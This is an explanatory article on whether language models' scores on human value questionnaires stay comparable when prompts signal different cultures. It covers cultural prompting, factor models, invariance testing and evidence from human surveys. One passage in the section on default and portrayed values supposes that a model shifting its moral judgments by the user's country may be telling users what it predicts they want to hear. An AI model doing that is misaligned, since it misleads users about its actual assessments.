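# Whether a Language Model's Value Scores Keep Their Meaning When the Cultural Prompt Changes

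## Value questionnaires, cultural prompts and three reasons an answer can change

Large language models express values when they give advice or answer a question of opinion, and researchers measure those values mostly with questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. Researchers often also tell the model whom to answer as. In an invented example, an evaluator asks a model a question from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey: would greater respect for authority be a good thing (1), a matter of indifference (2) or a bad thing (3)? The model picks 3 when told to answer as a person from Sweden and 1 when told to answer as a person from Egypt. Researchers have collected thousands of answers this way, and they usually interpret a difference between the answers for two countries as a difference in values.

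They may be right. The Egyptian prompt may cause a value shift, in which the model expresses more of some underlying value, such as attachment to tradition. Its answers to other questions about tradition should then change as well.

The same two answers could also come from item bias, where the answer to one question changes for a reason other than the underlying value. "Authority" might bring up police and ministries in a Swedish context and parents or religious teachers in an Egyptian one. Two imagined people equally attached to tradition would then answer differently. The change could also be a prompt artifact, an effect of wording, tone, option order or format that should not matter. Perhaps the model picked 1 because that option came first, and would have picked 3 for both countries if the list were reversed.

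An evaluator who has established a value shift can check its accuracy by comparing the model's answers with those of real Swedes and Egyptians. Item bias prevents that comparison, even if each answer is sensible on its own, and the remedy is to replace the question or correct for the bias statistically. A prompt artifact leaves the evaluator with no finding about Sweden or Egypt, and the remedy is to vary the prompt and report how much the answers vary. A developer who mistakes item bias for a value shift may retrain a model to remove a stereotype it never had, and one who dismisses a real stereotype as an effect of the prompt's wording will leave it in place. Value shifts, item bias and prompt artifacts can all affect the same answer, so the evaluator has to ask how much each contributes.

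### Items, latent values and scale scores

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire. A single item is weak evidence of a value, because people can give the same answer for many reasons. Someone may want more respect for authority because she cares about tradition, or because there have been burglaries on her street. Researchers therefore use several items whose answers they expect to share a cause. This shared cause is called the latent value, and nobody observes it directly. The scale score is the researchers' estimate of it, usually an average or a weighted sum of the answers.

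A difference in scale scores shows a difference in the latent value only if the items relate to that value in the same way for both groups, or under both prompts. Statisticians call this condition measurement invariance and test it at three levels of strictness (configural, metric and scalar).

Answers to human value surveys can depend on economic and political conditions as well as on the respondent's values. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, discusses a short battery by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists by the goals they choose for their country. One of the goals is fighting rising prices. When other researchers replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs version produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the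 prices version produced more when inflation was high. Another goal, protecting freedom of speech, would normally suggest tolerance, but Schwartz points out that an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might choose it too. The same difficulty could arise with a language model, because a prompt that names a country may bring in that country's prices and politics along with its values.

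### The questionnaires

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) observe in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* that most studies of models' values use surveys from a few traditions, mainly those of Inglehart and Christian Welzel, Shalom Schwartz, and Geert Hofstede. The World Values Survey is the most popular, but they warn that it is old and famous enough for current models to have memorized both its questions and its published results.

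National teams conduct the World Values Survey, mainly through face-to-face interviews with representative samples. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page, they have surveyed 97 countries in waves since 1981, using a questionnaire of about 250 questions. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. In a typical item, respondents rate how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10.

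Inglehart and Welzel used ten indicators from the survey to map the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the role of religious doctrine in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains this second axis as how free individuals are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives. The ten indicators cover happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, petition signing, God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, plus an index of political priorities from Inglehart's battery and another of the qualities that children should learn at home.

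Schwartz built the Portrait Values Questionnaire on a theory of ten basic values, among them tradition, security, power and self-direction. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait describes a woman who likes to have new ideas and do things her own way, and rating oneself as similar to her counts toward self-direction. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, the longest of which can also measure 19 narrower values separately.

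The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. In people, religiosity usually correlates positively with tradition and negatively with hedonism, and its correlations with the other values decline steadily around the circle from tradition to hedonism. If a culture cue raises a model's tradition score without changing the scores for neighboring and opposite values, an evaluator has reason to re-examine the tradition items.

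Schwartz also recommends a correction for response bias, the tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. For example, some people rate nearly every portrait as similar to themselves. The correction controls for each respondent's average over all items, or subtracts it, which leaves the relative importance of the values. Without a correction like this, a cue that only makes a model more agreeable would raise its score on every value.

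Hofstede's Values Survey Module grew out of surveys of IBM employees. Its current version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 questions on work, private life and general outlook, plus six on the respondent's background. One of the 24 is how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. It contributes to power distance, the degree to which the less powerful members of a society accept and expect inequality. Each of Hofstede's six dimensions uses four questions, and the weights that Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, list for power distance amount to this formula:

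power distance = 35 × (m7 − m2) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + a constant

Here m20 is a country's average answer to question 20, the one about contradicting the boss, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If a cue changes that average by one point on the five-point scale and changes no other answer, the power distance score changes by 25 points. Item bias in one question therefore directly affects the score.

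The four questions probably do not share a latent value. Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of the six scales on 22,863 people in 57 countries, using Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items in a scale move together. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.70. Across countries, alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. A negative alpha arises when items tend to move in opposite directions. Schwartz's 21-item version also scores low, averaging 0.57 across its ten values, though Schwartz chose its items to cover different sides of each value and expected modest figures. Hofstede's dimensions are also a poor match for personas because they distinguish national cultures rather than individuals, and a persona prompt usually asks for one person's answers.

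### Kinds of culture cue

A culture cue is any part of a prompt that signals a culture. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four kinds, illustrated here with Sweden.

| Culture cue | What the prompt contains | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | The item in Swedish, with no country named | Answer the item |
| User's country | A statement that the user is from Sweden | Answer the item for this user |
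| Assigned identity | An instruction to answer as a person from Sweden | Play a role |
| Request for a prediction | A question about how a person from Sweden would answer | Forecast someone else's answer |

Researchers sometimes combine these cues, and then they need a design that can separate their effects. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of a system called JEV, presents each Saudi and American persona in two languages. The personas name a country alone or add a gender, an age group or both, and each Saudi persona has an American counterpart. With 24 items, this makes 1,200 prompts, each sent 30 times. The study also varies how it gives the persona to the system, for instance by describing the respondent in the third person. If the Saudi–American gap changed substantially between these set-ups, part of it would be an artifact of the prompt.

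### Default values and portrayed values

These evaluations have two aims, and the same shift in answers can be a fault under one and a success under the other. Some researchers want to know what values a model shows by default. Wightman and colleagues, for example, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, with no persona and no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's message). Other researchers want to know how well a model portrays a population, which it must do if it is to stand in for survey respondents.

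When a model is asked to portray someone from a particular country, its answers should change with the country, and they can be compared with what people there told the survey. A model that gave identical answers for a Swedish and an Egyptian persona would fail. A model could portray both accurately by reproducing published averages from memory, but that would reveal nothing about its default values. Default values can't be checked against the survey in the same way, because no country's average is automatically the right answer for a model. A shift in them is also more worrying. If a model judges abortion differently once the user mentions living in Cairo, it may be telling users what it predicts they want to hear. Some developers would call that a fault and others would welcome it as personalization, so a shift caused by a cue about the user's country is the hardest to judge.

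The prompt has to make clear which of the two the evaluator wants. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses three templates: one tells the model to use its "default judgment without adopting a culture or persona", another asks for the values widely shared in a named culture, and a third asks it to simulate a single respondent with a given demographic profile. The analysis keeps the English answers for the default condition and, except for Singapore, the local-language answers for the role-play conditions. A gap between default and portrayed values therefore mixes the effects of role and language.

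### How the standard design arose

Researchers began giving models these surveys before the current chatbots existed. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) used Hofstede's questions and the World Values Survey on early multilingual models, and found differences between cultures that matched the human surveys only weakly. *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT Hofstede's survey in English and in local languages. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) gave six models 54 simulated identities, and found that the identities had less effect than switching between English and Chinese.

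Most later work follows *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). Its later version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Tao and colleagues asked each model the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and placed the answers on the map beside 107 countries and territories. Egypt is not among them because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there.

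The positions come from a principal component analysis of the human answers, which finds the weighted sums of answers that capture the most variation between respondents. The first two sums, rescaled, are the map's coordinates. They account for 39% of the variation in people's answers, so the map leaves out the other 61%. Applying the same weights to the models' answers gives the models' positions on the map.

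With no country in the prompt, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. To correct this, Tao and colleagues tried cultural prompting, in which the model answers as, for example, an "average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". GPT-4o's average distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57 map units, and it moved closer to 71% of them. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

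This became the standard design. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026) applied the map procedure to 93,312 generated personas. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of advice on mental health, quotes the country prompt almost word for word. Nguyen and Ahmad (*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, 2026) repeated the default part with twelve models and found that changing only the prompt's tone could move a model by up to 2.4 map units.

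To reduce prompt artifacts, Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings for every model except GPT-3. They acknowledge that this is not a comprehensive test, and the wordings differ only in near-synonyms such as "typical" for "average". They did not check for item bias. Scoring a model's answers with weights derived from human data assumes that the ten questions correlate in the model's answers as they do in people's, and still do when the country in the prompt changes. Even their default condition is partly a portrayal, since it tells the model that it is an average human being.

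A newer study, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), replaces the derived weights with a plain average of standardized answers, so that any gap between people and models comes from the responses and not from the scoring. The method would still not detect a question whose meaning differs between a Jordanian respondent and a model prompted to answer as a Jordanian.

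## What configural, metric and scalar invariance test

To find a question whose meaning changes with the prompt, an evaluator needs an explicit account of how an answer depends on the latent value. Survey researchers mostly use a factor model, which treats each answer as a straight-line function of the latent value plus some error. For one item under one culture cue, the formula is

x = a + λw + e

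Here x is the answer, w is the latent value, and e is the error, meaning everything else that influenced the answer. The intercept a is the expected answer when the latent value is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected answer changes when the latent value rises by one unit. Suppose an item on the importance of God, scored from 1 to 10, has an intercept of 5 and a loading of 2 on attachment to tradition. A persona one unit above zero on tradition should answer 7 on average, and one a unit below zero should answer 3.

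The intercept and loading may differ between cues. If the intercept is 5 under a Swedish cue and 6 under an Egyptian one, two equally traditional personas will answer a point apart. Measurement invariance excludes such cases. The psychometrician William Meredith defined it in 1993, and Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write a simplified version of the definition as

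F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

F is the probability distribution of the answers, and v is the group, here the culture cue. The left side is the distribution for respondents in group v with latent value w, and the right side is the distribution for all respondents with that latent value. If the two sides are equal, knowing the cue doesn't help predict a respondent's answer once their latent value is known.

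Under this definition, a cue can still change the answers, but only by changing w. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn against confusing invariance with equal scores. Invariant scores can be compared, and they may turn out to be equal or different.

### How researchers estimate loadings and intercepts

Nobody observes the latent value, so researchers work out the loadings from the way answers vary together. Suppose that the latent value has a variance of 1 and that the errors of different items are unrelated. The covariance between two items is then the product of their loadings, and three items are enough to solve for each loading:

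loading of item 1 = √(c12 × c13 ÷ c23)

where c12 is the covariance between items 1 and 2, and so on. If c12 is 0.48, c13 is 0.40 and c23 is 0.30, the loading of item 1 is √0.64, or 0.8. With more items there are more covariances than loadings, and software searches for the loadings that reproduce all the covariances as closely as possible. The intercepts come from the average answers, since an item's average equals its intercept plus its loading times the average latent value.

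The latent value has no natural unit or zero point, so researchers have to set both, as part of what statisticians call identification. They can set the latent value's mean to 0 and its variance to 1, or they can choose a marker item and express the latent value in that item's units. Using a marker is risky if it is the item whose meaning changes.

A factor model also needs enough items to be identified and tested. Three items give three variances and three covariances, and the model has to estimate three loadings and three error variances. Six unknowns can fit almost any six numbers, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the model is right. Four items give ten observed numbers and eight unknowns. The difference of two is the model's degrees of freedom, the number of ways it could fail to fit the data. Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire has only about two items for each of its ten values, which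 is too few to test a value on its own.

### The three levels

The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers state in advance which items belong to which latent value and fit that factor model to several groups at once. For a language model, each group would be the answers given under one culture cue. Researchers then refit the factor model, holding more of its parameters equal across the groups each time, and check how much worse it fits.

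Configural invariance requires the same items to load on the same latent values under every cue, but the loadings and intercepts may differ in size. Leitgöb and colleagues suggest checking that the model fits acceptably and that the standardized loadings exceed about 0.3 or 0.4. The test would fail, for example, if the item on respect for authority loaded with items on religion under an Egyptian cue but with items on policing under a Swedish one. There would then be no common scale for comparing the two. Passing the test still doesn't justify comparing scores across cues, because the latent value may have a different unit and zero point under each one.

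For metric invariance, researchers also hold each item's loading equal across the cues. They keep the latent variance at 1 under one reference cue and estimate it under the others. The latent value now has the same unit under every cue, so they can compare covariances and unstandardized regression coefficients. For example, an evaluator could test whether adding ten years to a persona's age raises its attachment to tradition as much under the Egyptian cue as under the Swedish one, but could not yet compare average attachment to tradition between the two cues. Similarly, Celsius and Kelvin thermometers show the same increase when a room warms, even though their readings differ.

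Scalar invariance adds the requirement that each item's intercept be the same under every cue. Researchers set the latent mean to 0 under the reference cue and estimate it under the others. The difference in an item's average answer between two cues must then equal the difference in latent means times the item's loading. Researchers need scalar invariance to compare latent means, as an evaluator does when she reports that a model is more traditional under one country's prompt than under another's.

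The general definition requires slightly more than scalar invariance. It covers the whole distribution of answers, so the error variances must also be equal, which is a fourth level called strict invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this level because it has no direct consequence for comparing latent means or associations.

Survey answers come in steps, but the formula above treats them as continuous. *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance* (Sokolov, 2019) describes the usual adaptation, in which researchers assume a continuous tendency behind each answer, with thresholds at which the respondent switches from one option to the next. Scalar invariance then requires equal thresholds instead of equal intercepts. Comparing thresholds can detect changes that don't show up in an item's average. For example, if a cue made a language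 model avoid both ends of the scale on one item, the average might stay the same while the outer thresholds moved apart.

### How researchers judge the fit

Loadings and intercepts are never exactly equal in a sample, so researchers have to decide how much loss of fit to accept when they constrain them to be equal. The oldest criterion is the chi-square difference test. Chi-square measures the gap between the observed data and the model's predictions, and researchers test whether the constraints increase that gap by more than chance would.

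*IRT studies of many groups* (Muthén and Asparouhov, 2014) applied this test to 17 civics questions that 29,449 fourteen-year-olds in 14 countries had answered in 1999. Equal loadings impose (17 − 1) × (14 − 1) = 208 constraints, which should raise chi-square by about 208 if the loadings are equal. The test statistic was 1,331. Equal thresholds impose another 208 constraints, and the test statistic for those was 11,375. Metric and scalar invariance both failed, and the thresholds were much further from equality than the loadings.

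Muthén and Asparouhov point out that sample size is part of the reason. Chi-square grows with the number of respondents, so even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. Sokolov cites simulations with 10 to 20 groups in which the test rejected invariance even though the data were fully invariant. The problem is worse for language models, because an evaluator can generate as many simulated respondents as she can pay for.

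Researchers therefore rely mainly on fit indices that depend less on sample size. The table gives the limits Sokolov lists. The limits on change come from Chen's 2007 simulations with two groups and apply when each group has more than 300 respondents. The last column gives the adjustments Rutkowski and Svetina proposed in 2014 for surveys of 10 to 20 groups.

| Index | What it measures | Usual limit for one model | Largest acceptable change from configural to metric | With 10 to 20 groups |
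|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated (1 is best) | Above 0.95, or at least 0.90 | Fall of 0.01 | Above 0.95; fall of 0.02 |
| TLI | The same, with a penalty for complexity | Above 0.95, or at least 0.90 | No common rule | Above 0.95 |
| RMSEA | Misfit per degree of freedom (0 is best) | Below 0.05, or at most 0.08 | Rise of 0.015 | About 0.10; rise of 0.03 |
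| SRMR | Typical gap between observed and predicted correlations (0 is best) | Below 0.08 | Rise of 0.03 | Unreliable |

Chen's rule gives priority to CFI and uses the other two as supporting evidence. Its limits for CFI and RMSEA are the same at the scalar step as at the metric step. Rutkowski and Svetina are more tolerant than Chen in some respects, but at the scalar step they allow RMSEA to rise by only 0.01, which is less than Chen allows. They later recommended allowing CFI to fall by only 0.004 when the model is estimated with a weighted least squares method designed for ordered answers. The same set of answers can therefore pass or fail depending on the estimation method and on whose limits the researcher uses.

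Sokolov's simulations covered 81 conditions with 10 to 50 groups. CFI generally distinguished fully invariant data from badly non-invariant data, but it sometimes failed to distinguish full invariance from small departures. TLI and RMSEA did worse, especially when the factor model was wrong in some other respect. The number of groups, the amount of non-invariance and other errors in the model jointly affected the indices, so Sokolov advises great caution even with his own suggested limits.

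Published results seem to depend on these choices. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed invariance tests in psychology and found that studies reporting the newer fit indices also tended to report higher levels of invariance. The review can't show that lenient criteria caused this, but the pattern is a reason to check which criterion a study used before accepting its claim that a questionnaire "passed".

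### An example with three items

Suppose three items measure attachment to tradition. Each has a loading of 1 and an intercept of 3.0, and the average latent value under the first cue is 0. Under a second cue, the average latent value rises by 0.3. The second cue also changes how the model interprets item 3 and raises that item's intercept by 0.9.

| | First cue | Second cue | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
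| Average latent value | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average answer to item 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Average answer to item 2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Average answer to item 3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Scale mean | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

An evaluator who looked only at the scale mean would report a value shift of 0.6, but the real shift is 0.3. The other 0.3 is item bias, because an extra 0.9 on one of the three items raises the mean by 0.3.

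Item bias can also hide a value shift. If the latent value had fallen by 0.3 and the intercept of item 3 had still risen by 0.9, the item averages would be 2.7, 2.7 and 3.6. The scale mean would be 3.0 under both cues, and the evaluator would conclude that the cue had no effect.

The metric test would detect nothing here, since the loadings are equal. At the scalar step, the factor model must explain rises of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.2 with a single change in the latent mean. If the three items have equal error variances, the best-fitting change is 0.6, the same wrong figure as before. Items 1 and 2 then average 0.3 less than predicted, and item 3 averages 0.6 more. The fit worsens, and the pattern of the errors suggests that item 3 is responsible.

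### Partial invariance and alignment

In this example, researchers would probably stop requiring equal intercepts for item 3 but keep the requirement for the other two items, which is called partial invariance. The estimated value shift would then be 0.3. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, the usual minimum is two items with equal loadings and intercepts in every group. Some studies have found that two are not enough, while a large 2019 simulation by Pokropek and colleagues found that partial invariance works under a range of conditions. If a questionnaire has only two items per value, one biased item puts it below the minimum.

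Choosing which items to release is the hard part. Researchers usually consult modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would fall if they dropped a given constraint. They release the item with the largest index, refit the model and repeat. Cheung (2025) objects in *Measurement Invariance* that when several indices are nearly equal, the order in which researchers release the constraints can change which items they identify as biased. With many countries and large samples, so many indices are large that the procedure can easily end at a wrong model. Item-by-item methods for detecting DIF, another name for item bias, also require researchers to choose which items to trust.

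The choice also depends on an assumption that the answers can't confirm. Another explanation fits the three-item data equally well: the latent value rose by 1.2, item 3 is unbiased, and the cue lowered the intercepts of items 1 and 2 by 0.9 each. An evaluator who had picked item 3 as the marker would reach this explanation. Most researchers would prefer the first one because it involves one biased item instead of two, but it may be wrong.

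The alignment method applies the same preference automatically. It starts from the configural model, in which the latent value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under every cue. Muthén and Asparouhov show that researchers can then assign any mean m and any standard deviation s to a cue without changing the fit, provided they adjust the other parameters to match:

new loading = old loading ÷ s

new intercept = old intercept − m × old loading ÷ s

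Software chooses m and s for each cue to minimize the total difference in loadings and intercepts between cues. The formula for the total favors a few large differences over many medium-sized ones. In the three-item example, the configural intercepts under the second cue are 3.3, 3.3 and 4.2. With m at 0.6, they become 2.7, 2.7 and 3.6, which all differ from the first cue's 3.0. With m at 0.3, they become 3.0, 3.0 and 3.9, so only one differs. Alignment would select 0.3, which is the correct value.

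It would fail if the cue raised the intercepts of items 1 and 3 by 0.9 each. The average answers would rise by 1.2, 0.3 and 1.2, and the solution with the fewest differences would put the value shift at 1.2 and treat item 2 as the biased one. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge this risk whenever most items share the same bias. Language models may be prone to it, since a cue that triggers stereotyped answers could affect most of a scale's items at once.

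As a rule of thumb, Muthén and Asparouhov consider alignment trustworthy when no more than about 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups. Above that, they recommend checking it with simulated data. When they combined the 1999 civics data with a 2009 survey of the same 14 countries, 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings differed, an average of 22%, and their simulations supported the resulting ranking of countries. Leitgöb and colleagues set the limit at 20%, but they add that the percentage isn't decisive, since alignment has worked with half the parameters unequal. It works if the true pattern of differences is also the simplest one that fits the data.

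A third approach suits questionnaires with many tiny differences between groups. Researchers use Bayesian statistics to estimate the model, assuming in advance that each loading or intercept differs between groups by a small random amount, for instance with a variance of 0.01. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend this approach when the differences cancel out across items and groups. If one item has a large bias, as item 3 does, the method pulls that item's estimate toward the average and distorts the estimates for the unbiased items.

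These corrections can change a survey's results, though sometimes by less than they first appear to. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalyzed a 12-item measure of trust in scientists with 69,534 respondents in 68 countries and regions. Configural and metric invariance held, but scalar invariance did not. Software could not find a solution for the partial model, and alignment gave usable results for only two of the four aspects of trustworthiness that the items cover. In the aligned ranking based on those two aspects, 62 of the 68 countries and regions changed position, one by 15 ranks. Dropping the other two aspects without alignment also changed 62 positions. Alignment itself changed the positions of 36 countries and regions, typically by one rank, and the rankings before and after it correlated at 0.995.

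None of these methods explains why an item behaves differently. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Invariance*, distinguish three sources of bias in human surveys: the concept may differ between cultures, a single item may be poorly translated or have local associations, or researchers may have collected the data differently, for example in sampling or interview mode. A prompt artifact in a language model is closest to the third. If the Swedish prompts list the answer options in one order and the Egyptian prompts in another, the intercepts may differ even though every item means the same under both cues.

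### Why a passed test does not prove equal meaning

Now suppose the second cue raises the intercepts of all three items by 0.9, while the latent value still rises by 0.3. Every average answer rises by 1.2. A single change in the latent mean fully explains this, so the data pass the scalar test with no loss of fit, and the evaluator reports a value shift of 1.2, four times the real shift.

The general case follows from the formula for an item's average answer. If a cue raises each intercept by some constant c times the item's loading, the average answer is

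a + cλ + λm = a + λ(m + c)

where m is the latent mean. The right-hand side is also the average for a cue that leaves the intercepts alone and raises the latent mean by c. The two cases predict the same averages, variances and covariances for any number of respondents, so neither a larger sample nor a better fit index can separate them. Loadings have a similar problem. If a cue multiplies every loading by the same factor, the data look exactly as they would if the latent value had become more variable.

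When the loadings are similar, any influence that raises all the items by about the same amount moves them roughly in proportion to their loadings. Response bias, such as a greater tendency to agree, could do this. Reverse-keyed items can expose this bias, because agreement lowers the score on them. A change in how the model interprets the questionnaire's purpose could also move the items in this way. If one country's prompt led the model to give publicly respectable answers, and the most traditional statements were also the most respectable, every item would move roughly in proportion to its loading.

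A failed scalar test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If the data are adequate and the limits sensible, a failure shows that no single change in the latent value can explain the answers, whereas a pass shows only that such a change is a possible explanation. To establish that it is the correct one, the evaluator needs evidence beyond the answers to those items, such as behavior that the value should influence.

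### Who counts as a respondent

All these estimates depend on differences between respondents. In a human survey, the respondents are people who hold the latent value to different degrees. A language model is a single system that can produce any number of answers. Sühr and colleagues asked in 2023 whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population, with each answer coming from one of its members. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) still lists the question as unresolved and argues that researchers should justify their choice of unit instead of making it ad hoc.

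The easiest way to obtain many answers is to send the same prompt repeatedly with different random seeds. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a 60-item personality questionnaire. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0, 0.5 and 1. Most items had no variance at any setting, so factor analysis was impossible. When the answers are identical, all the covariances are zero, and the formula for a loading gives zero divided by zero.

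More randomness would not necessarily help. If an evaluator asks each item in a separate conversation, the answers to one item are independent of the answers to another, so the covariances between items are zero apart from chance, however much the answers vary. Asking all the items in one conversation links the answers, but partly because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Sühr and colleagues used this tendency in another condition, where they fixed the answer to the first question and let the model answer the remaining 59. The latent value in such data is at best a temporary inclination within one conversation.

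Repeats can also make a small sample look large. Suppose an evaluator gives a questionnaire to 100 personas 30 times each, and 99% of the variance in the answers lies between personas. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.99) ≈ 101

The 2,900 additional questionnaires provide about as much information as one more persona would. Treating all 3,000 as independent could inflate chi-square about thirtyfold and lead to rejecting invariance over noise. Repeats are still useful for measuring how stable each answer is.

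Paraphrases of the prompt produce more variation, but the latent value is then the extent to which a wording shifts all the answers in one direction, for example toward tradition when the instructions are formal. That shift is an artifact of the prompt. A factor analysis across paraphrases could show whether wording affects the items together or separately, but not how a value connects them. The sample would also be too small, since the ten wordings that Tao and colleagues used would count as ten respondents and Chen's limits assume more than 300 per group.

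Using personas as respondents comes closest to a human survey. Sühr and colleagues used 100 personas, each made up of a few short statements about a fictional person, such as a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga and meditates. The latent value is how much of a trait the model attributes to the person it is portraying, and the loadings describe which attitudes the model portrays as going together in people. An invariance test examines whether these associations are the same for Swedish personas as for Egyptian ones, which is what an evaluator of portrayed values wants to know.

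The result depends heavily on the personas. If they differ in hobbies but not in anything related to religion or family, attachment to tradition will hardly vary and its loadings will be unreliable. If they state the value outright ("you are deeply traditional"), the items will correlate because the model is following an instruction. Detailed biographies that leave the value implicit avoid both problems, but the evaluator has to check that the value varies between them.

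With personas, an evaluator can also give the model the same biography twice, once as a Swede and once as an Egyptian, and compare the answers directly, which isn't possible in a survey of people. But the two sets of answers are then paired, like answers from repeated interviews with the same people, and the standard multi-group test assumes independent groups. Leitgöb and colleagues make this point about repeated interviews, which require a longitudinal version of the factor model. Alternatively, the evaluator can use different personas under each cue and give up the direct comparison.

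Finally, an evaluator can treat different language models as the respondents. The latent value is then a trait on which models differ, just as people differ in attachment to tradition. However, independent respondents are hard to find. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard in their 2026 paper, but many derive from the same few pretrained models. They also warn that invariance between models can't be taken for granted, since developers train them on different data. And a pattern across models need not hold within any one of them. For example, models that endorse one traditional statement more than other models do may also endorse the other traditional statements more, while a culture cue given to one of these models may change its answer to only a single item.

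The choice of respondent therefore limits what a test can establish. Personas are suited to testing claims about how a model portrays populations, and a collection of models to testing claims about how models differ. A claim about one model's default values is harder to test this way because, without a persona, the model's answers may barely vary.

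## Evidence from human surveys: do the questionnaires pass, and must they?

Surveys of people avoid this difficulty because they usually include more than a thousand respondents per country, who differ from one another. They also show how well the questionnaires work before any language model is involved. If Danes and Spaniards with the same latent value answer an item differently, a model that portrays both accurately should reproduce the difference.

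### Results from the World Values Survey

The two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, on which Tao and colleagues placed language models, have done poorly in invariance tests. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, used data from 1981 to 2014 to test both axes, along with the secular and emancipative values that Welzel later proposed as improvements. According to Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, they concluded that most of these scales are comparable only "among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". Sokolov adds that their test covered four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and that three of those four were represented by one country each.

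Sokolov tested the index of emancipative values in all ten zones. The index has twelve items in four components and is meant to measure people's desire for a life free from domination.

| Component | Items | Sokolov's result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Independence and imagination, but not obedience, as qualities for children | Fails configural invariance |
| Choice | Acceptability of divorce, abortion and homosexuality | Passes an approximate scalar test |
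| Equality | Rejecting priority for boys in education and for men in jobs and politics | Fails configural invariance |
| Voice | Priority for free speech, a say in government, and a say at work and in the community | Fails configural invariance |

For some zones, Sokolov had to remove items before the software could find a solution. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was below 0.3, negative or not significantly different from zero. Only the choice items had high loadings everywhere. They also passed the stricter tests across all the survey's countries under the Bayesian method that allows small differences between groups.

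The ten indicators behind the map include questions about abortion and homosexuality. Human respondents' answers to these two questions are therefore easier to compare across countries than their positions on the whole map, which also depend on questions about children's qualities and political priorities.

### Results from the short Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire did better. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, analyzed the answers of 39,596 people in 19 European countries and Israel, collected by the European Social Survey in 2002 and 2003. They found that some neighboring values correlated too strongly to measure separately, so they reduced the ten values to seven by merging power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) with benevolence (concern for people close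 to oneself). Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, questioned whether such merging is meaningful and proposed an alternative.

Davidov and colleagues also let four items load on a second value. Similarity to a person who wants to be rich, for example, counted toward power and against universalism and benevolence. With these changes, the results were:

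| Level | CFI | Change in CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.914 | | 0.012 |
| Metric | 0.905 | −0.009 | 0.012 |
| Scalar | 0.816 | −0.089 | 0.016 |

CFI falls by an amount just inside Chen's limit of 0.01 at the metric step, but by almost nine times that limit at the scalar step. RMSEA looked good throughout, so a researcher who relied on it alone would have missed the failure at the scalar step. Davidov and colleagues concluded that researchers can compare the 20 countries on how the values relate to other variables, but not on how important each value is on average.

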